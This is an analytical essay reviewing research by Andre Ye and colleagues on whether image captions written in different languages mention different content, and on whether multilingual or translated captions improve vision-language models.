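# Andre Ye and colleagues on how image descriptions differ across languages

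## The study and the assumption it questions

A caption is a short description of an image, written by a person or a model. Between 2023 and 2025, Andre Ye, Sebastin Santy, Jena Hwang, Amy Zhang and Ranjay Krishna, of the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, compared captions of the same images in seven languages. In one part of the study, they asked English speakers in the United States and Japanese speakers in Japan to caption the same photographs. One photograph shows a cat stretched out on its back in an armchair. The three English captions the team printed mention the cat, its pose or the chair, and one adds a pillow. All three Japanese captions, in English translation, mention an owl on the pillow. For another photograph, an English speaker wrote "Luggage left unattended at a table", while three Japanese speakers each described a man sitting or waiting near the luggage.

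The team selected these examples, though they call them representative, and the experiment was small, with ten speakers of each language and thirty images, according to *Computer Vision Datasets and Models Exhibit Cultural and Linguistic Diversity in Perception* (Ye, Santy and colleagues, 2023), the second of the paper's three versions. The larger claim, based on thousands of captions, is that a set of captions from several languages covers more of an image than an equally large set from one language. In the published version, *Semantic and Expressive Variations in Image Captions Across Languages*, Ye, Santy and colleagues (2025) count 46.0% more objects in the multilingual sets of human-written captions. This claim is about averages, and plenty of English speakers do mention the background.

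The assumption matters to computer vision because many systems learn from captions. A vision-language model trains on images paired with text and learns to match the two or to write the text itself. Its developers treat the text as ground truth, the labels that count as correct in training and testing. Most of this text is English, and Ye and colleagues point out that developers often filter out pairs in other languages. *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity Across Languages* (2025) makes a related criticism of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs whose labels come from a hierarchy of English nouns. A model trained on it therefore learns the categories in which English speakers name things. To build a captioning model for another language, developers frequently translate English captions. The resulting model writes in French or Korean, but Ye and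 colleagues expect it to still mention what English speakers noticed.

Ye, the first author, studied computer science and philosophy at the University of Washington, then went to MIT for a doctorate in computer science. According to the Paul and Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Andre Ye*, he wants to apply computing to philosophy, history and literature.

### The objectivity assumption

Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) set out the philosophy behind the study in *Cultural and Linguistic Diversity Improves Visual Representations*, the slides for a lab meeting on 28 November 2023, which share their title with the first version of the paper. The slides define perception as a relation between a subject, who perceives, and an object, which the subject perceives. On Ye's account, computer vision considers only the object and leaves out the subject, which he calls the "Collapse of the subject". He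 calls the premise behind this the objectivity assumption, which holds that everyone perceives the same salient content in an image, meaning whatever stands out enough for a viewer to notice or mention it.

For a long time the assumption did little harm, because the labels were so simple. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has ten possible labels, and five people who look at a 3 will all label it "3". ImageNet raised the number of labels to a thousand. LAION, from 2021, has no fixed list and pairs images with free text instead. The more detailed a label is, the more it reflects the person who wrote it. Ye's slides show captions of one seascape that differ even on the number of rocks. One reads "A large rock in the middle of the ocean", another reads "Two rocks standing on the sea", and only some mention the reflection in the water.

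Ye himself raises the obvious objection that free text varies because writers can choose what to say, so the variation need not tell us anything about perception. He replies that nobody wants a caption to list everything in an image, so whoever writes one has to judge what is worth mentioning, and researchers should study that judgement. That seems right, but it shows only that the variation is worth studying. Five Americans would disagree about the rocks too, so evidence against the objectivity assumption has to show that captions differ more between groups than within one. The team built their comparison around that test, setting three captions in three languages against three in one.

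Ye and colleagues' main evidence that computer vision researchers hold the assumption is a 2012 paper by Alexander Berg and colleagues, *Understanding and Predicting Importance in Images*. Berg's team wanted image search to take account of what people care about. They wrote that someone who searches for "tree" does not want an image with "a tree that no person would ever mention". In the first version of their paper, Ye and colleagues answer that a designer who has considered only some viewers may say "no person" would mention a tree that other people would mention.

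The quotation fits Ye's definition a little awkwardly, because Berg and colleagues focused on viewers and assumed they were much alike. That assumption is narrower than "perception is objective", and it is the one that comparing captions can test.

The rest of the evidence comes from the field's practices. Ye and colleagues observe that almost no widely used vision dataset includes information about its annotators' backgrounds, whereas datasets in language processing and medical imaging, where researchers expect background to matter, do. Common metrics also average over the differences between annotators. But cost or privacy could explain the missing information just as well, so these practices may show indifference to the role of background more than a considered belief about it.

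### The psychology behind the argument, and its critics

Ye doubts the assumption because of findings in cross-cultural psychology. In the experiment closest to captioning, Takahiko Masuda and Richard Nisbett showed Japanese and American participants short animations of underwater scenes and asked what they had seen. Americans usually began with a large fish in the foreground. In *East, West cultures may see things differently, says ISR researcher*, Nisbett told The University Record that a typical opening remark was about a fish, apparently a trout, moving to the right. Japanese participants were far more likely to begin with the surroundings. Over the whole description, they made 65% more observations about the background than Americans did, according to Ye's slides, and mentioned about twice as many relations between objects and background. Nisbett thinks this is because Westerners think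 more analytically, attending to objects and their categories, while East Asians think more holistically, attending to context and relations.

A description given afterwards depends on what the speaker saw, what they remember and what they think worth reporting. Chua, Boland and Nisbett (2005), in *Cultural variation in eye movements during scene perception*, tried to separate these by recording where people look. They showed American and Chinese graduate students at the University of Michigan 36 pictures, each with a single animal or thing in front of a complex background. Each picture stayed up for three seconds while the student rated how much they liked it. After exclusions, the analysis covered 21 American and 24 Chinese students.

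For the first 300 to 400 milliseconds the groups did not differ. Then the Americans looked at the object, on average 118 milliseconds sooner than the Chinese students, and kept their eyes on it longer. The Chinese students made more fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) on the background. They also recognised an object less often when it reappeared against a new background, and Chua and colleagues concluded that the difference in gaze probably underlies the difference in memory. Their own footnote gives that conclusion little support. Of the 18 correlations they computed between eye movements and the memory effect, two were marginally significant, and they could readily interpret neither.

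The result has also not always replicated. In a 2009 paper subtitled "Does a cultural difference truly exist?", Kris Evans, Caren Rotello, Xingshan Li and Keith Rayner showed American and Chinese participants real-world pictures of the same general kind and found similar eye movements in both groups. Cognition and Culture reprinted the abstract under the title *Cultural differences in scene perception?*

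Other studies have found a difference, though not on every measure. *Cultural variations in global and local attention and eye-movement patterns* (Čeněk, Tsai and Šašinka, 2020) compared Czech and Taiwanese students viewing scenes with one or two focal objects. In both types of scene, the Czechs made more fixations on the focal objects and spent less time on the background, but the two groups were alike in where they looked first. *Culture Modulates Eye-Movements to Visual Novelty* (Goh, Tan and Park, 2009) also found some differences between Chinese Singaporean and American viewers, although both groups' eye movements responded to changes in the objects.

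Ueda and Komiya (2012), in *Cultural Adaptation of Visual Attention*, found that participants looked over a wider area, and less at central objects, after seeing a series of Japanese scenes, while American scenes had no such effect. If gaze can shift within one session, it is not a fixed trait of a nationality. Where people look probably does differ across cultures, but the difference is modest, tends to appear after the first glance, and is absent in some samples.

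Ye's other psychological example, the Müller-Lyer illusion, holds up less well. Two lines of equal length end in arrowheads, pointing inward on one line and outward on the other, and one line looks longer. W. H. R. Rivers reported in 1901 that people on Murray Island, off Australia, were less susceptible to the illusion than Europeans. In 1966 Marshall Segall and colleagues found significant differences across 17 cultures. Popular Science's *Are These Lines The Same Height?* reports that Bushmen in southern Africa did not show the illusion at all. The usual explanation, known as the "carpentered world", is that people who grow up among straight edges and right angles learn to see such figures as three-dimensional corners, and so misjudge the lines.

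Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, reject this explanation. The illusion still works when the lines are curved or even replaced by dots, as Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* recounts. If people learned the effect from carpentry, it should require something that looks like carpentry. The wider dispute is still open, because researchers who tested a larger range of illusions have since reported large differences between city dwellers in Britain and the United States and villagers in Namibia.

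This matters little for captions. The Müller-Lyer illusion concerns how long a line looks, and nobody supposes that the English speakers were unable to see the owl. The underwater scenes are a better precedent, because there too the researchers measured what people chose to report. But if people differ only in what they report, the findings support a claim about description, not about perception in the stricter sense. Ye questions that division in the slides, treating eye tracking as a measure of the more subconscious part of perception and language as a measure of the more conscious part, and asking whether someone whose eyes merely "flicked over" a thing has really perceived it. This use of "perception" is defensible, but broader than many vision scientists would accept.

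It is also unclear whether culture or language causes the differences. Nisbett's theory groups Japanese and Chinese people together as East Asians, so it predicts that they will describe pictures in similar ways. *Japanese Versus Chinese Differences in Picture Description and Recall*, a paper that a blog reproduced in 2010, found that they did not, and presented this as evidence for linguistic relativity, the thesis that the language people speak influences how they think. Ye and colleagues concede on their slides that linguists no longer much favour the strong form of the thesis, but they cite milder cases, such as Russian verbs of motion, which encode the direction and means of travel. They use language as a widely available proxy for an annotator's background. They do not try to separate the effects of culture from those of linguistic convention, and count both in any differences they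 find.

### Three titles

That decision left open exactly what the study was about, and Ye and colleagues changed their wording twice. The title of the first version, from October 2023, was *Cultural and Linguistic Diversity Improves Visual Representations*, which referred to culture and claimed an improvement. In the second version, which cites work from 2024, they wrote only that datasets and models "exhibit" diversity in perception. They also renamed the objectivity assumption the "homogeneity assumption", which better describes what Berg's team had taken for granted. But they still called language "a rough proxy to culture" and listed "Perception is not objective" among the implications of their results.

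Ye and colleagues published the paper in 2025 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, as *Semantic and Expressive Variations in Image Captions Across Languages* ("Variation" in their own copy), a title that mentions neither culture nor perception. In the second version they had credited psychologists, anthropologists and philosophers with strong evidence "that perception is subjective". In the supplement to the final version they instead credited them with strong evidence that "salient visual features differ systematically across cultures and languages". They first warned against the stereotype that all speakers of a language "perceive the world similarly", but in the final text they changed this to "describe the world similarly". They added there that their claims are about distributions over many samples, not about every speaker. They also removed the use of language as a proxy for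 culture from their list of limitations, since the paper no longer depended on it.

The final wording is easier to defend because the team measured captions. But some of the earlier ambition remains in the published abstract, where Ye and colleagues still write of "perceptual modes" and conclude that different languages "bias people and models to focus on different visual concepts". That conclusion treats language as the cause, although the comparison does not separate a language from its speakers' culture.

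## How captions in seven languages were compared

Ye and colleagues took several captions of one image, listed everything the captions mentioned, and checked whether the list was longer when the captions came from different languages instead of one. They compared captions written by people and by two AI systems in English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

### From captions to counts

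The best software for listing what a caption mentions works only in English. So the team first had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, translate every caption into English "exactly with all details". They cared more about completeness than fluency, since an object lost in translation would look like one the writer never mentioned.

A second language model then turned each translation into a scene graph, a list of the objects in a caption, their attributes and the relations between them. "A red boat on a river" becomes (boat, red) and (boat, on, river), or two objects, one attribute and one relation. Two captions may use different words for the same object, such as "person" and "man", so the team merged such words to avoid counting the object twice. They chose which words to merge using WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and embeddings, which represent texts as lists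 of numbers that are close together for similar texts. When in doubt, they merged the words. The result is the union of the scene graphs, in which each shared item counts once.

Write G(x) for the scene graph of caption x, and |G| for the number of objects in a graph. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be captions of one image in the same language, and let b and c be captions of it in two other languages. The team compared two averages, taken over many images:

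E |G(a₁) ∪ G(a₂) ∪ G(a₃)|  and  E |G(a₁) ∪ G(b) ∪ G(c)|

They counted relations and attributes the same way. If speakers of every language tend to mention the same things, the two averages should be about equal. Disagreement within one language raises the first average too.

Three captions from the team's study of English and Japanese speakers show how this works, with pairs instead of triples. Two English speakers wrote "Two very small boats on a river" and "toy boats in the water". A Japanese speaker wrote, in translation, "Two boats on the water and a building in the back". If "river" and "water" count as the same object, the English pair has two objects, boat and water. Replacing the second English caption with the Japanese one adds a third object, building. The number of relations rises from one to two, but the attribute "toy" is lost.

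In this example, the mixed pair beats the English pair only because the Japanese captions are fuller. Another Japanese speaker mentioned two boats on the river and "a model of the town in the distance", so the two Japanese captions together have four objects. The English pair and the Japanese pair average three, the same as the mixed pair. A fair test has to compare multilingual sets with the average of all the monolingual sets, not just with the English ones.

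The counts also depend on the translations. Fifteen native speakers of the other six languages each rated 30 of them, giving an average of 4.68 out of 5, where 5 meant entirely accurate. They judged that the translations kept 98.42% of the important visual information. German scored highest, at 4.95, while Japanese and Korean scored 4.48. However, the raters saw only captions written by the two AI systems, so the check did not cover the human-written captions that produced the paper's largest numbers.

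Details lost in translation would shrink the counts. A more serious risk is that GPT-4 may pick different English words for the same thing depending on the original language, which would make multilingual sets look richer than they are. Merging removes some of these false differences. The team also compared the untranslated captions using multilingual embeddings and found that the multilingual sets were still more varied, though they caution that such embeddings also pick up traces of the language itself.

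### Captions written by people

The human captions come from Crossmodal, a dataset that Thapliyal, Pont-Tuset and colleagues built at Google to test captioning models and described in *Crossmodal-3600* (2022). It has 3,600 images from around the world, with captions in 36 languages. The annotators first rated English captions that a model had written for a batch of 15 images. They then wrote their own captions in the target language, without the English ones in view. Thapliyal and colleagues added the rating step to keep the style consistent across languages, but it probably also made the captions more alike in content. If so, Crossmodal understates the differences between languages.

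Ye and colleagues calculated their published 46.0% increase in objects from averages of 2.98 for monolingual sets and 4.35 for multilingual ones. Relations rise by 66.1% and attributes by 66.8%. These figures compare averages over all the languages, but in the text Ye and colleagues wrongly attribute them to sets of one English, one French and one Chinese caption. For those sets, the paper's table gives increases in objects, relations and attributes of about 43%, 56% and 86% respectively. The second version's abstract also includes a figure of 46.0%, but for the increase in attributes, alongside 29.9% for objects and 24.5% for relations.

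A bigger problem is that the sets may differ in size. Three captions usually mention more things than two do, whatever the language, so the 46.0% supports the team's claim only if both kinds of set had the same number of captions. The multilingual sets draw on three languages and so have three captions, but Crossmodal has too few captions to match that in every language. By Thapliyal and colleagues' count, every image has exactly two captions each in English and Russian and at most two in Japanese, so nobody could build a set of three different captions in any of those languages. A third caption exists for about 38% of images in German, 37% in French, 8% in Korean and 1% in Chinese.

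In the first version of their paper, Ye and colleagues noted that Crossmodal guarantees only two captions per language and image, so in one test they compared pairs of captions with other pairs. It is unclear how they filled the monolingual sets for the published object counts. If they compared two captions with three, some of the 46.0% comes from having a third caption, whatever its language.

The test with pairs, which measures the distance between the embeddings of two captions, gives some idea of how much this could matter. For human captions in the first version, the distance averages about 0.41 when both captions are in the same language and 0.44 when they are in different ones, about 8% more. Two Chinese captions are as far apart as a Chinese and a French one. For captions from Google's system, in sets of three, the distance between the two least similar captions roughly doubles, from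 0.19 for English alone to 0.37 for English, French and Chinese. On this measure, then, mixing languages matters far less for people than for the AI system. In the published object counts, it matters more for people (46.0%) than for the AI systems (21.9%). Unequal sets would produce such a reversal, but they may not be the cause, because embedding distances and object counts measure different things.

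The team's experiment with English and Japanese speakers avoids the problem because the sets could be made equal in size. In the published version, mixed sets of these captions have 8.4% more objects. This is cleaner evidence than the Crossmodal result, but it comes from a small experiment in two languages. It does not contradict the larger figure, because this experiment used larger sets, and a new caption can add less to a larger set. A matched comparison of three human captions with three would probably give a number between the two.

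### How the captions are worded

Captions can also differ in wording while they mention the same things. To measure this, Ye and colleagues defined the expressive coverage of a set of captions T, for any score M that assigns a number to a text:

cover(T) = max M(T) − min M(T)

One of the five scores is concreteness, on which "purple" gets 4.04 out of 5 and "beautiful" gets 2.16. Two captions with those scores would have a coverage of 1.88, the difference between the scores. The other four scores measure how analytic, confident, spontaneous and positive a text sounds, and come from a program that matches words against psychological dictionaries.

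The results for human captions are mixed. In the first version, the coverage of concreteness averages about 42% of the scale for monolingual sets and 43% for multilingual ones, and the German, Chinese and Japanese sets each beat the multilingual average. The difference is clearer for spontaneity, at 32% to 42% for monolingual sets and 52% for multilingual ones. The object counts are much better evidence, because the coverage measure depends entirely on the two most extreme captions in a set, and one word can greatly change the dictionary score of a ten-word caption.

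### What speakers of different languages mention

A total does not show which objects account for the difference. To examine this, Berger and Ponti (2024), in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, translated captions from 31 of Crossmodal's languages into English, matched the nouns to WordNet categories, and calculated how often captions mention a thing that is in the image. They recorded by hand which of 25 broad categories each image contains and discarded mentions of anything else. This removes many translation errors and invented objects that an object count alone would include.

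Speakers of every language tend to mention animals, food and people when these are present, each in roughly two thirds of captions. They rarely mention bags, watches or jewellery. Mentions of the sky vary most from language to language, followed by mentions of plants and mountains. These are mostly background, which fits the psychological studies that inspired Ye. It also fits the team's remark in the second version that the objects missing from English sets tend to be in the background.

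Berger and Ponti also found that speakers of neighbouring or related languages mention more similar things. The correlations are weak, at 0.34 for geographic distance and 0.26 for family relationship, but statistically significant. Random variation between annotators does not easily explain this, because it would not depend on geography.

They warn, however, that Crossmodal employed only two annotators per language, so a difference between two languages may reflect the habits of a few individuals. Thapliyal and colleagues write only that two annotators captioned each image, and mention a pool of annotators for each language, so more people may have taken part. But the concern still applies if the pool was small, to these results as well as to Ye's, which use the same captions.

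To get around this, Berger and Ponti compared English and Japanese in much larger collections, with about 120,000 images and five captions per image in each language. The Japanese captions mention clothing far more often, but separate projects gathered the two collections. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (van Miltenburg and colleagues, 2017), an earlier comparison of Dutch, English and German, lists the design of the captioning task as a source of variation, alongside individual traits and culture. The larger collections avoid Crossmodal's possible shortage of writers, but they do not hold the task constant as Crossmodal does.

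### Captions written by models

Ye and colleagues collected three AI-generated captions per language for each Crossmodal image from Google's Vertex API, a commercial service, and from LLaVA, an openly available vision-language model. In the published version of the paper, multilingual caption sets from the two systems together have 21.9% more objects than monolingual sets.

LLaVA is the more informative of the two, because its developers trained it on English data and its ability in other languages comes from the language model inside it. It processes the image identically whatever language the prompt is in, so any difference must come from the language side. Its Japanese and Korean were too poor to use in the second version, which leaves five languages.

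The Vertex result calls for more caution. Judging by the embedding distances in the first version, three Vertex captions in one language differ less from each other than two human captions do. When captions are this repetitive, almost any change to the set will add something. Some of the added objects are also only more detailed descriptions of what was already there. The team gives the example of a keyboard and its CTRL key, which count as two objects.

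Ye and colleagues consider the objection that a multilingual model may have "different language modes" that act like separate models, so that its captions vary across languages for the same reason that captions vary across models. They reply by comparing sets of captions from one model in several languages with sets of English captions from several models. In the first version, a set of Vertex captions in English, French and Chinese has 4.31 objects on average, while an English set that combines Vertex with two models trained on English data has 4.63. For LLaVA the figures are 5.87 and 6.65. So changing the language adds nearly as much as changing the model. This shows that the effect is large, but it does not answer the objection, because separate language modes would produce the same result. If those modes come from differences in training data, the captions may reflect the data more than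 how speakers of each language describe images.

The published paper also reports that any two languages share only 63.1% of their objects on average. The underlying counts match the Vertex captions, so this too is a result about a model. Two sets of captions in the same language would surely not overlap completely either, so judging whether 63.1% is low requires a baseline, such as how much two separate sets of three English captions share. The team had only three Vertex captions per language and image, too few for that comparison.

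Differences between pairs of languages are more useful because they can be compared with each other. Dividing each overlap in the first version by the average size of the two sets gives about 66% for pairs of European languages, 64% for pairs of East Asian languages and 61% for pairs with one language from each group. The pattern agrees with Berger and Ponti's, but the gaps are small.

Models can mention objects that are not in the image, so the team compared Vertex captions with Visual Genome, a dataset of images in which people have densely labelled the objects. In the published version of the paper, monolingual sets mention 1.55 of the listed objects per image and multilingual sets mention 1.92, an increase of 23.9%, so invented objects cannot explain the whole effect. In the first version, whose counts differ, going from English alone to English, French and Chinese adds 0.61 objects per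 image, of which 0.35 are on the Visual Genome list. The other 0.26 are errors or real objects that the annotators left out, such as a wheelchair in one of the team's examples.

### A test of newer models

Sabir, Gasper and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models*, cite Ye's study and test later models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 3. They had GPT-4o judge whether each caption begins with the background or with the main object, rather than counting objects. On 5,000 photographs, GPT-4o's own captions began with the background 19.8% of the time in English and 28.6% in Japanese. When they gave the judge a different set of examples to learn from, the figures were closer, at 19.2% and 23.6%. Three native Japanese speakers also checked 200 photographs and classed about 18% of GPT-4o's Japanese captions as starting with the background, compared with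 29% for the judge.

Much of the gap seems to come from grammar. Of the English captions written by people, 12.3% began with the background. After machine translation into Japanese, 27.5% did, the same share as in a separate set of Japanese captions written by people. Translation changed the word order, but it cannot have changed what the writers noticed. Word order does not affect Ye's method, because a scene graph ignores the order in which a caption mentions things. Sabir and colleagues' results concern that order, so they do little to show whether newer models mention different objects in different languages.

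## Whether multilingual captions make better models

Ye and colleagues claimed in the paper's first title that diversity "improves visual representations", but counting objects in captions cannot establish that. A model may gain nothing from captions that mention more, or may gain only on tests written in the same style. The team's evidence about training comes from a small experiment. Other researchers have run far larger experiments, but they changed the images along with the captions.

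### The fine-tuning experiment

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned eight copies of GIT, a vision-language model that writes captions, on the same 1,800 Crossmodal images. They trained seven copies on captions from one language each, and the eighth on an even mix of all seven. They used English translations throughout, so the copies differed only in whose descriptions they were trained on. Each copy then captioned another 1,800 images, and the team scored its captions against eight sets of reference captions, one for each language and one for the mix.

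The score, SPICE, compares the scene graph of a generated caption with that of a reference. Let P be the share of the generated caption's items that are also in the reference, and R the share of the reference's items that are also in the generated caption. Then:

SPICE = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference is "a red boat on a river" and the model writes "a boat on a river". All three of the model's items are correct, so P is 1. It leaves out the colour, one of the reference's four items, so R is 0.75 and the score is 0.86.

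If everyone described images alike, it should not matter whose captions a model learned from. Here is part of the second version's table for captions from Google's Vertex service:

| Fine-tuned on | English test | French test | Chinese test | Japanese test | Mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| French | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Chinese | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
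| Japanese | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Mixed | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

In all seven languages, the model trained on that language scores best. On average, a single-language model scores about 0.26 on its own language and 0.23 on the others. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned what speakers of each language tend to mention. That is plausible, but SPICE scores also rise when a caption matches the reference's level of detail, as the missing colour shows. Some of the advantage may therefore come from how much the captions mention, regardless of what they mention.

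Ye and colleagues also say that the mixed model does consistently well on every test set. It does, with scores from 0.23 to 0.25, but to two decimal places the French-trained model matches it on four of the eight sets and beats it on the other four. Those four include the mixed set, which should have suited the mixed model best.

The results for human-written captions matter more, because a model wrote the Vertex captions. Those results are in the supplement to the published version, *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (2025). For six of the seven languages, the model trained on that language scores best on it. The exception is Chinese, where the mixed model scores 0.131 and the Chinese-trained model scores 0.124, below the French and Russian models too. The supplement's summary table nevertheless lists the Chinese-trained model as the best on Chinese. It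 also lists the mixed model as the best on the mixed set, although the French-trained model scores higher there, 0.154 to 0.151.

In the second version, Ye and colleagues wrote that the mixed model came second in five of the seven languages, behind only the model trained on that language. Their table shows it second in four, first in Chinese, and third in English and German. That is still a good record, but the French-trained model again matches it. Both average 0.149 over the six languages other than French, although the mixed model was trained on captions from all six and the French-trained model on none of them.

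The English-trained model has the largest home advantage on human captions, at 0.254 against 0.182 for the next best. Only the English captions needed no translation, so this model may have learned their vocabulary as well as their content. But the English Vertex captions needed no translation either, and the gap there is only 0.02, so the habits of Crossmodal's English annotators may explain some of the difference.

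A third set of results, for captions from LLaVA, adds no evidence because all 36 published scores match the Vertex scores after rounding. An earlier version has the same figures. The LLaVA table is almost certainly the copy, because the Vertex table also covers Japanese and Korean, which the team left out for LLaVA. Even the mixed model's scores match, although its LLaVA training set would have contained five languages instead of seven.

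The experiment supports the fairly narrow conclusion that training a model on captions in one language prepares it best for captions in that language, usually by a small margin. Ye and colleagues give one score for each pairing and do not estimate how much it would vary between runs, so differences of 0.01 or less mean little. The experiment does not show that a mixture of languages produces a better model than a well-chosen single language.

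### Translation artefacts

The models might also have learned traces of translation. If German sentences keep a recognisable structure when translated into English, a model trained on them would do well on other translations from German, even if German speakers mentioned the same things as everyone else.

To test whether translation artefacts could explain their results, Ye and colleagues turned every translated caption into an embedding and trained a simple classifier to guess its original language. The classifier was right 16.43% of the time, compared with 14.29% for random guessing among seven languages. They concluded that the artefacts do not explain their results.

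However, the classifier should also have detected differences in content. If Japanese speakers mention backgrounds more often, Japanese captions should have been easier to recognise. A result so close to chance seems to be as much evidence against the team's main finding as against artefacts.

One possible reply is that captions vary mostly because images vary, so differences between languages may be visible only when captions of the same image are compared. A mention of an owl on a pillow gives the classifier little information about the writer's language without evidence that other people left the owl out. GIT could still learn these differences, because it receives the image as input and can learn which parts to mention.

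This reply defends the claim that the captions differ in content, but it also makes the check less reassuring. Embeddings mostly reflect meaning, so they may leave out the quirks of grammar that the team was looking for. A better check would subtract the average embedding of all the captions of an image before classifying each one, and would run a second classifier on grammar alone.

### The curse of multilinguality

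Developers have a practical reason to leave other languages out. In their 2023 slides, Ye and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Alexis Conneau and colleagues on the "curse of multilinguality", the finding that adding languages to a model of fixed size can lower its performance in each one. On this view, adding languages gives more people access to the model but makes it worse for existing users.

Ye answers that the trade-off does not account for what the additional data contains. If captions from other languages describe things that English captions omit, a model could learn more about images from them, whatever language it works in. In the second version, he and his colleagues suggest that this might be an "inversion of the curse of multilinguality".

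The curse and the benefit could both be real, since the curse comes from making one model handle many languages, while the benefit would come from what people wrote in them. Translation offers a way to get the benefit without the curse. The slides propose translating the non-English part of LAION, a web collection, into English and using it to train an ordinary English CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. Ye wanted to know how the result would differ from a multilingual CLIP and from one trained only on text originally written in English, but noted that so much translation would be expensive.

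### Training on translated web data

Two of Ye's co-authors, Santy and Krishna, joined a team that tried this the following year with another web collection, DataComp. The team's paper, *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues, 2024), names Ye's study as a partial inspiration. The team started with 128 million captioned images, about a third of them with English captions, and translated all the captions into English with an openly available model.

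They then filtered the data, as developers usually do, with a model that scores how well each caption fits its image. Such filters tend to favour English. English dominated the top fifth of the original captions, but most of the top fifth of the translated captions came from other languages. Nguyen and colleagues trained a new CLIP model on each selection, for the same number of steps, and tested it on 38 tasks. One was ImageNet, where the model had to pick the right label for a photograph without training on that task.

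| Training data | Pairs (millions) | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| English captions only | 16.0 | 0.283 | 0.327 |
| Original captions, all languages | 25.6 | 0.316 | 0.350 |
| Same images, captions translated | 25.6 | 0.304 | 0.331 |
| New selection after translation | 25.6 | 0.329 | 0.359 |
| Both selections together | 51.2 | 0.336 | 0.361 |

Translated data improved performance even on ImageNet, whose photographs come largely from North America and Western Europe. With ten times as much training, the combined data's lead over the original captions grew from 2.0 to 4.2 percentage points. On GeoDE, a collection of photographs of everyday objects from six world regions, the combined data also raised accuracy in the lowest-scoring region from 68.8% to 72.5% with the shorter training.

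In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) found nearly the opposite for ImageNet. They trained SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, on three sets of image-caption pairs from the web: English only, all languages, and all languages with every caption translated into English. They trained each model on 10 billion pairs and repeated each kind of training three times.

The models trained on translated global data scored 68.2% on ImageNet, compared with 70.4% for the English-only models. They were also worse at finding the right caption for a photograph in COCO, another widely used and mostly Western dataset, scoring 54.0% compared with 59.3%. They did better on tests with more varied images, most clearly on landmarks, where they scored 49.5% compared with 43.8%. In one example, the English-only model mistook Iran's Milad Tower for Canada's CN Tower. On photographs of household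 items, the gap in accuracy between the richest and poorest homes was 27.4 points for the models trained on global data and 32.5 for the English-only models.

The two results may differ because the teams had different amounts of English data. In Nguyen's main runs, the English-only model saw each of its pairs about eight times, so pairs from other languages gave the other models something new to learn from. Google's collection is far larger, and if English pairs are plentiful, each foreign pair replaces an English one that would probably have helped more on a Western test. The advantage Nguyen found also grew with longer training, which fits this explanation because longer training repeats the same data more often.

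Developers can avoid most of the loss. When Pouget and colleagues trained a model on translated global data for five sixths of the time and on English data for the rest, it scored 70.3% on ImageNet, almost the same as the English-only models. Its landmark score was 45.9%, so it kept about two of the nearly six points gained.

Their comparison also gives a partial answer to Ye's question about a multilingual CLIP. With the same images, the models trained on English translations beat those trained on the original languages by 1.4 points on ImageNet and 3.3 on landmarks. That looks like the curse of multilinguality, though the tests used English labels, which favoured the models trained on translations. When the team used only the image half of each model to predict the country where a photograph was taken, the two kinds of model were about equally good. With 25 training examples per country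 from GeoDE, the models trained on the original languages scored 37.1%, those trained on translations 36.5%, and the English-only models 23.2%.

### New images or new descriptions

These gains could come from differences in the images rather than in how people describe them. Japanese web pages have different photographs as well as different text. Nguyen and colleagues give the examples of stoves, which look very different in their English and non-English data, and the kiji, Japan's national bird, which English pages rarely name. A model trained on photographs of more kinds of stove learns more about stoves, even if everyone describes them identically. In the slides, Ye explicitly excludes this kind of diversity from the study, which concerns different descriptions of the same image.

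One of Nguyen's controls suggests that the improvement came from the images. When the team kept the images selected by the original captions and only translated the text, ImageNet accuracy fell from 31.6% to 30.4%. The team attributes the drop to translation errors, which are common with the broken phrases found on web pages. Translation improved the model only when it also changed which pairs passed the filter. But this control cannot rule out a benefit from different descriptions, because a translation adds no information to the original caption.

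A second comparison comes a little closer because it keeps the images constant. The two filtered selections shared about two thirds of their images. In one run the team used a single caption for each shared image, and in another they used both the original caption and its translation. Adding the second caption raised ImageNet accuracy from 32.9% to 33.6% but slightly lowered the average over all the tasks. With longer training, it raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.5 points and the average by 0.8 points. However, the second caption is still a translation of the first, so it doesn't add a description by a second person who looked at the image.

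Richer descriptions can also simply be longer. Pouget and colleagues tested their models on Crossmodal and found no significant difference between English-only and global training when the captions were in English or translated into it. But all the models matched images and captions more accurately when the captions were translated from other languages than when they were written in English. The English-only models matched 62.7% of images to the right caption with the translations, compared with 50.6% with the English originals. Pouget and colleagues found that the non-English captions tended to be more detailed, which they suspect reflects the individual annotators more than their cultures.

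In Ye and colleagues' published counts, the English sets of human captions average 2.59 objects, the fewest of the seven languages, while the German sets average 3.16 and the Japanese 3.41. A developer could therefore get fuller captions without mixing languages, by replacing English captions with German ones or perhaps by asking English speakers to write more.

A fair test would compare captions from several languages with captions from several English speakers, using the same images and the same number of equally detailed captions for each image. Ye notes in his slides that Wikipedia and LAION contain images with two or more captions, which could supply the data. Of the experiments here, Ye's fine-tuning comes closest to this test because it keeps the images constant. But its single-language sets have only one caption per image, and if the mixed set does too, no model could learn from several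 captions of the same image.

### Native and translated captions

The evidence is better for a more modest benefit, that captions by native speakers help a model serve people who speak their language. Ye and colleagues recommend training on such captions wherever possible, instead of translating English ones. They cite earlier projects in which models trained on native captions did better than models trained on translations, and suggest that differences in content may explain why. Their fine-tuning results fit this explanation, since nearly every model did best on captions from the language it was tuned on, even after the team had translated everything into English.

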